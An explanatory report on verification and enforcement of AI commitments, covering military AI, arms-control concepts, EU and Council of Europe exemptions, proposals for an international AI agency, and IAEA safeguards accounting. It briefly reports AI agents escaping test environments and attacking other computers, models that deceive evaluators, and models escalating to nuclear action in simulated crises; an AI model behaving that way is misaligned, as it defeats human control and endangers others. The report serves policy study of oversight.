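# Why no international body enforces AI safety commitments, and whether military AI commitments can be verified

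## Verification, enforcement and military AI explained

States have promised to keep military artificial intelligence (AI) under human control, but nobody has the power to check whether they do. The most recent promise came in November 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to the US Treasury secretary, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The reported terms don't include an inspector or a penalty.

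Arms control, the practice by which rival states agree to limit their weapons, faced this difficulty long before software could select targets. Some of its treaties provide for inspectors and laboratories, but others are only promises. Most of the terms needed to discuss AI commitments come from this field, and distinguishing between them clears up much of the confusion about a missing "AI enforcement agency."

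### From a rule to a penalty

Making and enforcing a commitment involves four separate jobs: setting the rule, collecting information about what the parties are doing, judging whether that conduct complies, and imposing consequences on a party that has broken its commitment. In practice, different people do these jobs under different powers, although talk of "policing" AI treats them as one.

The parties to an agreement negotiate its wording, which determines much of what anyone can check later. *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), a UN report by experts from sixteen governments, including the United States, Russia and China, says that the ability to detect a breach depends partly on how precise the obligation is. An inspector can check a limit on tanks by counting them, but cannot check a requirement for "a human being involved" until the parties agree what that person must see, how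 much time the decision allows, and whether the person can still stop the attack.

*Monitoring* means collecting data. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London verification centre VERTIC, gives as examples seismic stations that detect underground nuclear tests and video cameras inside a facility. States also monitor one another without asking, using their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, which are called *national technical means*. A satellite needs no permission from the country below it, but an *on-site inspection*, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility or weapon, needs consent, which the host usually gives in advance by joining a treaty.

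*Verification* means monitoring a party's conduct to gather evidence, then judging whether the evidence shows that the party is keeping its commitment. Under the larger treaties, more serious matters go to higher levels for judgement. Agency officials raise a minor lapse directly with the state involved. The head of the agency can take a more serious one to an executive body of member governments, and if those governments cannot agree, a conference of all the parties may have to decide. A treaty between two states has only a joint commission. If the commission deadlocks, the aggrieved state is left to respond alone and may leave the treaty. The government experts wrote that even where an international body has a mandate to verify, states are ultimately responsible for assessing compliance.

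*Enforcement* means imposing consequences on a party that has broken a commitment, and the agencies do little of this themselves. Some can suspend technical assistance or membership rights, but the agencies refer more serious measures to other states or to the UN Security Council. The handbook's glossary uses the word "enforcement" only for action by the Council.

The handbook also lists the enforcement provisions of the main treaties, and AI is not unusual in lacking them. The entry is "None" for the 1925 Geneva Protocol on poison gas, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the Outer Space Treaty and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. The entry for the Biological Weapons Convention is only a referral to the Security Council.

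People who ask for an enforcer usually mean a *supranational body*, whose decisions bind states even when they haven't consented to each one. Almost no international agency fits that description. The Security Council comes nearest, since its decisions bind every UN member and it can impose sanctions or authorise force, as it did to make Iraq give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. But any permanent member can veto a draft resolution, and UNIDIR and VERTIC add that states ignore many of the resolutions that pass. The United States, China and Russia all hold a veto, so on military AI the Council would have to act against some of the states that can block it.

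Arms control usually has no enforcer. Military AI is worse off than nuclear or chemical weapons because it also has no agency to collect the data or judge compliance.

The historical record suggests that filling those posts is worthwhile even while no international body can punish violations, because in arms control the other parties do most of the punishing. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether it succeeds, while the fear of retaliation in kind has had a large one. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always brought violations by the other. But a state can respond to a violation only if it detects it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make the same point about AI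 rules. They argue that timely enforcement depends on verification, and that a state that cannot check its rivals has reason to fear that its own restraint will leave it behind. They are also wary of technical tools that would both verify and enforce, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

### The systems and their parts

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention in those tasks. This definition is close to the working text in the UN talks. An example is a drone that flies to an area, classifies a vehicle as a tank and strikes it, all without an operator's approval.

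A *decision-support system* analyses data or proposes targets while a person formally decides. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes commercial command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. It also describes the Pentagon's plan to link command systems across its forces, which uses AI for much of the work between sensing and acting. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to bring in nuclear command, control and communications.

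Promises of *human control*, meaning a person's real ability to judge, approve and stop a use of force, are hard to apply to decision-support tools. An officer who has a few seconds to accept or reject a proposed target formally makes the decision but may have little control over it. The quality of the advice is also a concern. In experiments that Fujimoto and Benz summarise, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes abruptly, and most on rare occasions chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues later got similar results from twelve newer models. Playing a government in a simulation differs considerably from advising a staff officer, so these results are better evidence that the models can behave badly than of how often they would.

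Either kind of system may use an AI *model*. *Training* produces the model. A program works through large amounts of data and keeps adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the *model weights*, until the outputs are good enough. The finished model consists of these weights, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. Meta tried to restrict access to its language model LLaMA, but the weights soon appeared on a public message board. *Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to label an image or draft a plan. *Compute* is the processing that AI chips do during training and inference. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

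Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while using the trained model once takes far less computing power. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that chip controls are most effective at limiting access to a capability when they target training. An outside observer can look for the large buildings where training happens and the electricity they draw, but has almost nothing to look for once somebody has copied the trained model onto the computer in a weapon.

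### What a state could promise, and what others could see

A state could make a commitment about *capability* (not to have something), *process* (to build or test something in a certain way) or *use* (to use something in a certain way). Breaches of some of these commitments would be much easier to see than breaches of others.

One way to limit capability is to limit training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a rule that no state may carry out a training run above an agreed amount of compute. Inspectors would have to find the chips, rule out facilities that cannot support such a run, and check that the rest are doing something else. A capability limit can also apply to the weapon. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that if governments feared swarms of small anti-personnel drones, they could ban all small armed drones, with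 or without AI, because outsiders can see a drone's size and payload but not its software. Cold War negotiators similarly limited whole classes of missile, although their real concern was the nuclear warhead. The drawback is that such a ban also covers weapons that would otherwise be permitted, which militaries will be reluctant to give up.

Baker and colleagues give an example of a process commitment about testing: the most capable new models must undergo specific tests of how much they would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and any unmanageable risk must be dealt with before wide release. To check compliance, an outsider needs the test results and some form of access to the model and its code, to confirm that the tested model is the one that later goes into service. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a score below the agreed limit proves that the rule was kept but does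 not show whether the rule addresses the danger.

The clearest example of a commitment on how military AI is used is the statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima in November 2024, which affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes it from the White House. Outsiders can observe some uses of AI. For example, other navies could watch how an uncrewed warship behaves near their own vessels, and states could agree on how such a ship must signal before it opens fire. But Lamberth and Scharre judge that an adversary probably could not observe a restriction on AI in nuclear command.

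Commitments about capability are therefore the easiest to observe when they cover something large and physical. A promise not to possess a particular algorithm is also about capability, but it is about as hard to check as anything in this field. Commitments about how AI is used inside a command post are the hardest to observe, and they are the kind that American and Chinese leaders have chosen to make.

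Military AI commitments are hard to verify mainly because a weapon with advanced software can look exactly like the same weapon without it. Even if inspectors read the code, the host can install a different version after they leave, far faster than it could build a missile. Lamberth and Scharre discuss devices that would stay on the weapon and report every software change, but warn that a routine update on the eve of a conflict could set off an alarm that other states take for a breach. Another option is to fix the permitted code permanently in hardware, but that would make later corrections difficult.

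Giving the other side enough access to verify compliance may also reveal a weakness that it can exploit in war, a problem known as the *transparency-security trade-off*. The problem applies to every weapon, but it is acute for software because inspectors often need to examine the same information that the state needs to protect. Methods that verify how a program behaves without disclosing its contents might one day ease this problem.

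Fujimoto and Benz think lack of access is only part of the problem. They argue that existing verification tools rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and that AI has nothing comparable that would detect a harmful outcome before it happens. Interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer a model into parts that people can understand, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts at large would accept as conclusive. This is a strong objection to any rule that a system must be safe or reliable, but a much weaker one to a rule about how many chips a building contains.

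AI is also *dual-use*, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The chips and models behind a chatbot can also be used for military targeting. The government experts noted in the 2000s that violations involving dual-use items may be impossible to detect, or to confirm as illicit even once detected.

Unverified promises can still have value. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions require no formal inspections, and the ban on blinding lasers, which depends on what a weapon's designers intended, has held so far. Lamberth and Scharre's explanation is less comforting for AI, because they find that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable, and many militaries expect AI to transform warfare.

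States that are not ready for limits can start with *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise that reduce misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for AI arms control proper, and suggest using these measures in the meantime. A state can also try to prove its own good conduct without a treaty that obliges it to, which Patton and Podvig (2025) call demonstrative verification in *Verification Without a Treaty*. The state publishes a detailed protocol, relies on open data that others can examine, and perhaps invites independent observers.

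### Five questions for any commitment

The same five questions apply to a commitment about a uranium plant, a missile, a vaccine laboratory or a data centre.

1. What is there to check? The answer may be a capability, a process or a use, and a vague rule may leave nothing definite.
2. Who does the checking? It could be an international agency, a rival state with its own satellites, or the state that made the promise.
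3. What evidence can they get, and how soon? Perfect detection is unnecessary, because a would-be cheat can never be sure of escaping notice. But the evidence has to arrive while the other parties can still respond.
4. What secrets must the inspected state give up? A state that expects to lose more from the inspection than from the cheating of others will refuse it.
5. What happens when they find a breach, or when a state shuts the door? Under some treaties the refusal of a compulsory inspection can itself count as a violation. A commitment with no right of inspection leaves other states to draw their own conclusions from a closed door.

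## Plans for an international AI agency, and why none exists

No outside body can inspect a government's military AI at a rival's request. Several organisations study advanced AI or write rules for it, and the European Commission can fine the companies that make it. But the governments that drafted the main international texts excluded defence from them. Proposals for a stronger body have circulated since 2023, and in September 2026 leaders from twenty countries backed one. Most of those proposals don't mention armed forces.

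### Where the existing bodies stop

The United Nations has two bodies devoted to AI, both created by the General Assembly in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of forty experts who assess research on the technology's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties. The resolution that created them limits both to the non-military domain, and even there they have little power. The panel must inform policy without prescribing it, and the dialogue ends in a summary by its chairs. In September 2026 the panel released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), but its experts have no right to enter a laboratory.

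Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, thinks the UN has confined itself to the "demand side" of AI, helping countries receive the technology and cope with its effects. On the supply side, where companies build and release *frontier models* (the most capable at a given time), he finds no multilateral body with technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work.

The European Union goes much further. Under its AI Act of 2024, the Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine the providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is therefore close to a supranational enforcer of AI rules, at least for companies that sell in Europe. But Article 2(3) exempts any AI system marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".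 The exemption applies to any type of organisation, including private contractors.

The Act's military exclusion depends on what a system is used for. The recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, say that a system built for an army comes under the Act once someone uses it for civilian or police work, even temporarily. The exclusion also refers to AI *systems*, while the Act has separate rules for general-purpose *models*. The Commission therefore oversees a model that a company sells to the public, but not the targeting software that an air force builds on top of it. According to the recitals, the exclusion exists because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and because public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. However, international law has no treaty specific to military AI and no agency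 to check compliance.

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states best known for its human rights court, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and the United States was among the first to sign. Under Article 3(4), matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". Another paragraph of the article lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, as long as they respect international law and their own democratic institutions. The convention has no inspectorate. For everything it does cover, each party supervises itself through its own oversight bodies and reports to a conference of the parties.

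Two national institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine frontier models before their release. As Accascina points out, both work through voluntary agreements with the large laboratories. Governments can also block this access. The Trump administration had barred American laboratories from giving the British institute early access to their models, and lifted the block on 11 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

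The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, is voluntary too. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's proposed replacement for the term "artificial intelligence".) The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. An external auditor would be better than relying on a company's word, but CNA reports that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Its only parties are the president and American companies, so it gives no foreign government a right to check anything.

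### What the proposals would create

Talk of an "IAEA for AI" spread in the spring of 2023. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. That May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote in a post called *Governance of superintelligence* that any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, should come under an international authority. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer could deploy a model. A month later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, but noted that only member states could create one.

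Guterres then appointed an advisory body, which published its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report did not recommend an agency at that stage. It proposed lighter institutions, including the scientific panel and the policy dialogue that the General Assembly later created. It added that if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated, states might have to consider a stronger institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement. In July 2025 the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation to work mainly on development and coordination.

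Governments returned to the idea of an international AI agency after AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026. On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa, as well as the president of the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. A News reported that Støre compared the institution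 to the IAEA.

The appeal is weaker than the comparison suggests. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or publishing a manual for national agencies. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The signatories write that AI must remain under human control and that its use must comply with international law. This could apply to armies as well as companies, but they never mention weapons or armed forces. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was among the first to sign. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed the appeal the same day and repeated its wording about an institution.

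In the same month, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published a plan that does cover the military, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, they proposed red lines around nuclear command systems, human control over the most consequential cyberattacks, and a military hotline for incidents involving AI. Jiang also wanted the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they could not use the term for different degrees of machine autonomy. Despite the headline, the proposals as reported are nothing like the IAEA's safeguards, because they include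 no agency or inspectors. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

On 13 October 2026, 463 scientists from 34 countries, including the well-known AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published an open letter with a narrower proposal. They wanted developers to start by *air-gapping* AI models capable of carrying out cyberattacks, cutting them off from the internet and other outside networks. An international body would then standardise safer ways of giving the models access. Organisations would have to report containment failures to the body, which would keep a register and eventually make it public, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The recommendations apply to "organizations" that develop, deploy or test such models, and state no exception for military cyber commands. They also do not explain how the body would learn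 of a failure that one of these commands kept secret.

| Proposal | Powers | Members | What sets it in motion | Military systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders, May 2023 | Inspect, require audits, test, restrict deployment | Not specified | A project passes a threshold of capability or compute | Not mentioned, though "any" project could include them |
| UN advisory body, September 2024 | No agency yet; perhaps verification and enforcement later | UN members | Risks become more serious and more concentrated | Left open |
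| Norwegian-Finnish call, September 2026 | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | UN members | Models cross capability thresholds, still undefined | Not mentioned |
| Sisson and Jiang, September 2026 | No agency; red lines, shared definition, hotline | United States and China | An incident involving military AI | Yes, the main subject |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Standardise containment, register failures | Not specified | A model escapes containment | Not mentioned, and no stated exception |

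Only one plan was written for military AI, and it includes no institution. The plans that do include one leave open whether it could enter a military site. Outside government, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have drafted a more ambitious agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and verify that its members complied.

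The IAEA's method of looking for missing material transfers badly to AI, although supporters of a purely civilian agency might answer that the IAEA also does much of its work in civilian facilities. Taking plutonium from a store leaves less plutonium there, but copying a model's weights from a company's server to a defence ministry's leaves the company's copy intact. An AI agency that stayed out of military sites would need some other way to notice that a civilian model had acquired a military use.

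### Why governments have not built one

No treaty obliges any state to admit AI inspectors, and neither General Assembly resolutions nor a secretary-general can impose that duty. This is the simplest explanation for why no international AI agency exists, but states write treaties when they want them, so it mostly leaves open why they have not written this one.

Even if enthusiasm for an international AI agency grew, the agency would be slow to arrive, partly because treaty-making between the nuclear powers is in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, the University of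 Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, judges that rebuilding the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes in several regions.

Defence secrecy explains more of why no agency exists. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities are so sensitive that the two countries will find mutual transparency difficult in the near term. Sun also lists verification and a lack of strategic trust among the obstacles. The European texts suggest that the reluctance extends well beyond the great powers, since the governments that agreed to some of the world's strictest AI rules, and to fines for breaking them, exempted their own armed forces.

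But defence secrecy cannot explain why there is no agency for *civilian* AI, whose inspectors would never need to see a weapon. States also do not always refuse inspection. They have opened missile bases and chemical plants to foreign inspectors when they received something worthwhile in return, usually the same access to the other side. To accept inspections of AI, they would have to believe that a similar bargain was worth the exposure.

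The two leading states do not appear to believe this yet. At a Security Council meeting in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. The Straits Times reports that Trump has warned that broad restraints could hand China an advantage. The newspaper's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* says Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance, and has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. In 2023, when the press speculated about a joint ban on AI in autonomous weapons and nuclear command, Breaking Defense already saw no sign that either country would accept a binding restriction.

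States may resist limits on AI for two reasons, and an agency would help with only one of them. The first is that a state may be willing to accept a limit but fear that its rival will cheat. *AI needs trust* (2026), a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats this fear as the major obstacle to an agreement on slowing frontier development. Better verification would ease it. The second is that a state may not want to be bound even if everyone else keeps the rules. The country that is ahead may want to extend its lead, while the country that is behind may fear that a cap on training would keep it in second place permanently, and more effective inspection would make that position harder to escape. China's complaint about measures that stop it from catching up is an example. No inspection technology would resolve this objection, but a limit that left the follower some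 room to grow might.

Private ownership, often cited as the difference between AI and nuclear weapons, complicates inspection but is a weak explanation for the absence of an AI agency. The IAEA deals with governments, while an AI inspector would want to see the trade secrets of competing companies, and a government would need domestic law to let the inspector in. But governments already have considerable power over these companies. Accascina describes how, in 2026, an export-control suspension took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later the US Department of Commerce authorised its release to roughly a hundred American institutions. The White House took both decisions. A government with that power could probably also make a company admit inspectors.

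The companies may even welcome a multilateral evaluation. Accascina thinks they already submit to voluntary tests partly because the tests give them a credential to cite. Customers outside the United States and Britain might trust a multilateral credential more, and it could spare the companies a separate arrangement with every country. This is plausible for a company that expects to pass, but one with something to hide can decline a voluntary test.

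The lack of an agreed standard is a problem. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, explains that China's binding rules mostly apply when a company offers an AI service to the public. Regulators can then inspect the company's training data and algorithms. A newer Chinese framework, which is only guidance, names dangers that also worry American researchers, such as models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants independent evaluators inside AI laboratories, with continuing access during training. His proposal is not US law, and Chinese rules give outside evaluators no such role.

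An inspector from an international agency would therefore have no agreed list of what to inspect or when. But agencies can help write standards, which is much of the work that the Norwegian-Finnish appeal and the scientists' letter propose for them. Some rules, such as a limit on training compute, also need very little agreement about what makes a model safe, so the gap in standards doesn't rule out every kind of inspection.

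Of these explanations, the calculations of Washington and Beijing seem to matter most. The other obstacles would remain if both governments wanted an agency, but their officials could start working on them. If either government doesn't want one, inspectors would not get access even with a perfect standard and a willing industry.

### The case against an agency

Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, quoted in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), calls an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely and verification technically almost impossible. He says the most advanced work may be secret, and the technology has many users, spreads quickly and can be built into many civilian and military systems.

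Kozyulin is right about finished software, for the same reasons that copied weights are so hard to trace. But he was discussing calls for a comprehensive ban, and an agency need not police every use of AI. The Lowy Institute gives the example of a cap on the compute that anyone may use to train new models. Relatively few facilities can carry out the largest training runs, so inspectors would have far less to check than Kozyulin implies. However, such an agency would have little to do with the military commitments that states have made, which concern how armed forces use AI.

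Other critics think an agency is unnecessary. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October 2026 that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign their letter. CNA reports that he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI.

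The signatories concede part of LeCun's point. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, a report by the technology site Lowyat.NET, they called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better procedures could have prevented. But engineering failures are a reason to keep an incident register. Investigators also treat air crashes largely as engineering failures, and airlines are safer because those investigators share their findings. Several companies have reported breaches, so the problem isn't limited to one careless laboratory. Virkkunen's confidence is harder to share for military AI, since the Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military purposes.

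A more practical objection is that talk of inspection could spoil the modest cooperation now possible. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and continue their dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against approaching this dialogue like an arms control negotiation. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, had suggested that the two governments could use it to define red lines on issues such as cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. Brookings considers even that too much to expect from the next phase, and recommends regular contact between technical experts in the relevant government agencies.

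This is sensible advice for the next meeting, because experts who have never discussed how AI systems fail are unlikely to agree on how to inspect them. But contact between experts gives neither side a way to check whether the other is keeping its promises, and political leaders have already made promises without waiting for the experts.

Accascina disputes the claim that an agency is politically impossible. He writes that in 1953 nuclear capability was similarly concentrated in the United States and the Soviet Union, which appeared to rule out any arrangement. The IAEA was nonetheless operating four years later because, he argues, both sides had concluded that seeing each other's activities was better than not seeing them. As a small first step, he proposes that the UN form a standing evaluation unit from existing resources, such as its International Computing Centre, and invite the laboratories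 to extend to it the voluntary agreements they have with the British and US governments.

The IAEA is a weaker precedent than he makes it sound. It began in 1957, but its inspectors never took charge of the American or Soviet weapons programmes. It mostly inspected other countries, and its most intrusive work came later, in those that had promised not to build nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, because companies there build the most advanced models. Accascina's evaluation unit avoids this difficulty by being voluntary, which makes it more achievable. But like the British institute, it would depend on the laboratories' goodwill, and it could not examine a military model that no company had submitted.

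An international inspectorate would also need staff whom both powers trusted. The Lowy Institute commentary argues for using states without frontier laboratories, because a state that hosts them might go easy on its own laboratories or use an inspection to spy on a rival's methods. Australia has no frontier models to protect and has long experience with nuclear monitoring, including 21 stations in the international network that detects nuclear tests. In 1996 it rescued the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by taking the text to the General Assembly after negotiations had stalled. The commentary acknowledges that Beijing is unlikely to see Australia as neutral because of its alliance with the United States, and proposes it as one contributor to a multilateral body. Australia's AI Safety Institute is currently an advisory body with no explicit verification mandate.

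The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it. Its monitoring stations work anyway, and governments use their data. A coalition of middle-sized states could similarly build the technical side of AI verification without waiting for the United States and China. But on-site inspections under the treaty cannot begin until it enters into force, and an AI body without American and Chinese consent would face the same limit.

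### Since October 2026

Public reporting up to early December 2026 includes no draft statute for an AI agency from any government, and no agreement on the thresholds at which the Norwegian-Finnish institution would convene states. The reported terms of the November agreement in Shenzhen include nothing new on inspection. The most concrete change of the autumn came two days before the scientists' letter, when the Trump administration let the British institute resume its early tests. That decision only restored a voluntary arrangement between two allies.

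Researchers have moved towards smaller measures. In November, Perry World House launched a project to find steps on AI and nuclear weapons that China, the United States and the other nuclear powers might accept outside a traditional treaty. Its analysts think agreement may be easier on the use of AI with nuclear weapons than on other AI or nuclear issues. If they are right, the first verifiable rule on military AI may come from an agreement between a few nuclear states, and an international agency might only come later, if at all.

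## Nuclear safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Its *safeguards* are the accounting, surveillance and inspection of nuclear material. Most safeguards rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five members as nuclear-weapon states. All the others promise never to acquire such weapons and to let the agency check. In June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the IAEA.

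### From a declaration to the Security Council

A state first declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA director general's June report to the agency's governors, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The state also submits the design of each plant, so inspectors know where material should enter, move and leave. They compare the drawings with the building, because an extra pipe or an unmarked room could be used to remove material unseen. Under the original rule, a state could submit the design as late as 180 days before a plant received its first nuclear material. Under the current rule, the design is due as soon as the government decides to build.

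Each plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the state passes them on to the agency. Inspectors check these accounts against the material. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure the radiation from the contents and send small samples to a laboratory. Measuring everything would take too long, so they pick items at random, and the operator can't know in advance which ones they will choose.

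Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor a site between visits. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, gives as examples video cameras in spent fuel stores and seals on parts of a reactor. A broken seal shows that somebody may have got in, though a seal can't keep anyone out. As long as the seal is intact and the camera has recorded nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on their last measurement. The agency calls this *continuity of knowledge*. If it is interrupted, inspectors have to measure again.

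Analysts in Vienna combine each state's accounts with inspection results, satellite images and other information, and the agency draws a conclusion about each state once a year. The strongest is the "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which implies that the agency has also found no sign of a secret programme. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, notes that 75 states have received it and that the agency is still evaluating another 63 that have accepted the necessary inspections. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency could draw no conclusion for 15 states in 2024, all of which had outdated agreements meant for countries with little or no nuclear material.

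If the evidence is inconsistent, the agency first asks the state to explain. The director general can then take the matter to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. Thirteen hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's general conference elects the other 22 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The Board votes on whether the state has broken its agreement. If it finds a violation, then under the agency's statute it "shall report" this to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Council then decides how to respond.

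The IAEA's safeguards operation is small for what it covers. An IAEA publication from the early 2020s lists about 870 safeguards staff, of whom around 275 regularly inspect sites. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. Rafael Grossi, the director general, told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent over 14,000 days in the field at more than 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

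The IAEA spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards in the early 2020s, and voluntary contributions added to that. A company spends far more on one large AI data centre. Closer scrutiny of a single country takes a disproportionate share of the money. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of verifying Iran's 2015 nuclear deal and exercising extra inspection rights there at €10.4 million a year, and relied on voluntary contributions for €4.6 million of it.

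### What the accounts can and cannot catch

Inspectors cannot track every gram, so the agency works with a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount a state would need for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. The agency also aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a set time, which is shortest for material that a state could turn into a weapon fastest.

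| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

To see whether anything is missing, inspectors calculate a *material balance*:

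opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel, ships out 7,900 kg and ends the year with a measured stock of 1,060 kg.

1,000 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 1,060 = 40 kg

The plant should hold 1,100 kg of plutonium, so 40 kg, or five significant quantities, is missing on paper. But someone may not have taken it, since plutonium sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, and nobody can measure a highly radioactive solution perfectly. The agency expects a measurement error of about 1 percent at a reprocessing plant. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so measurement error alone could explain the missing 40 kg.

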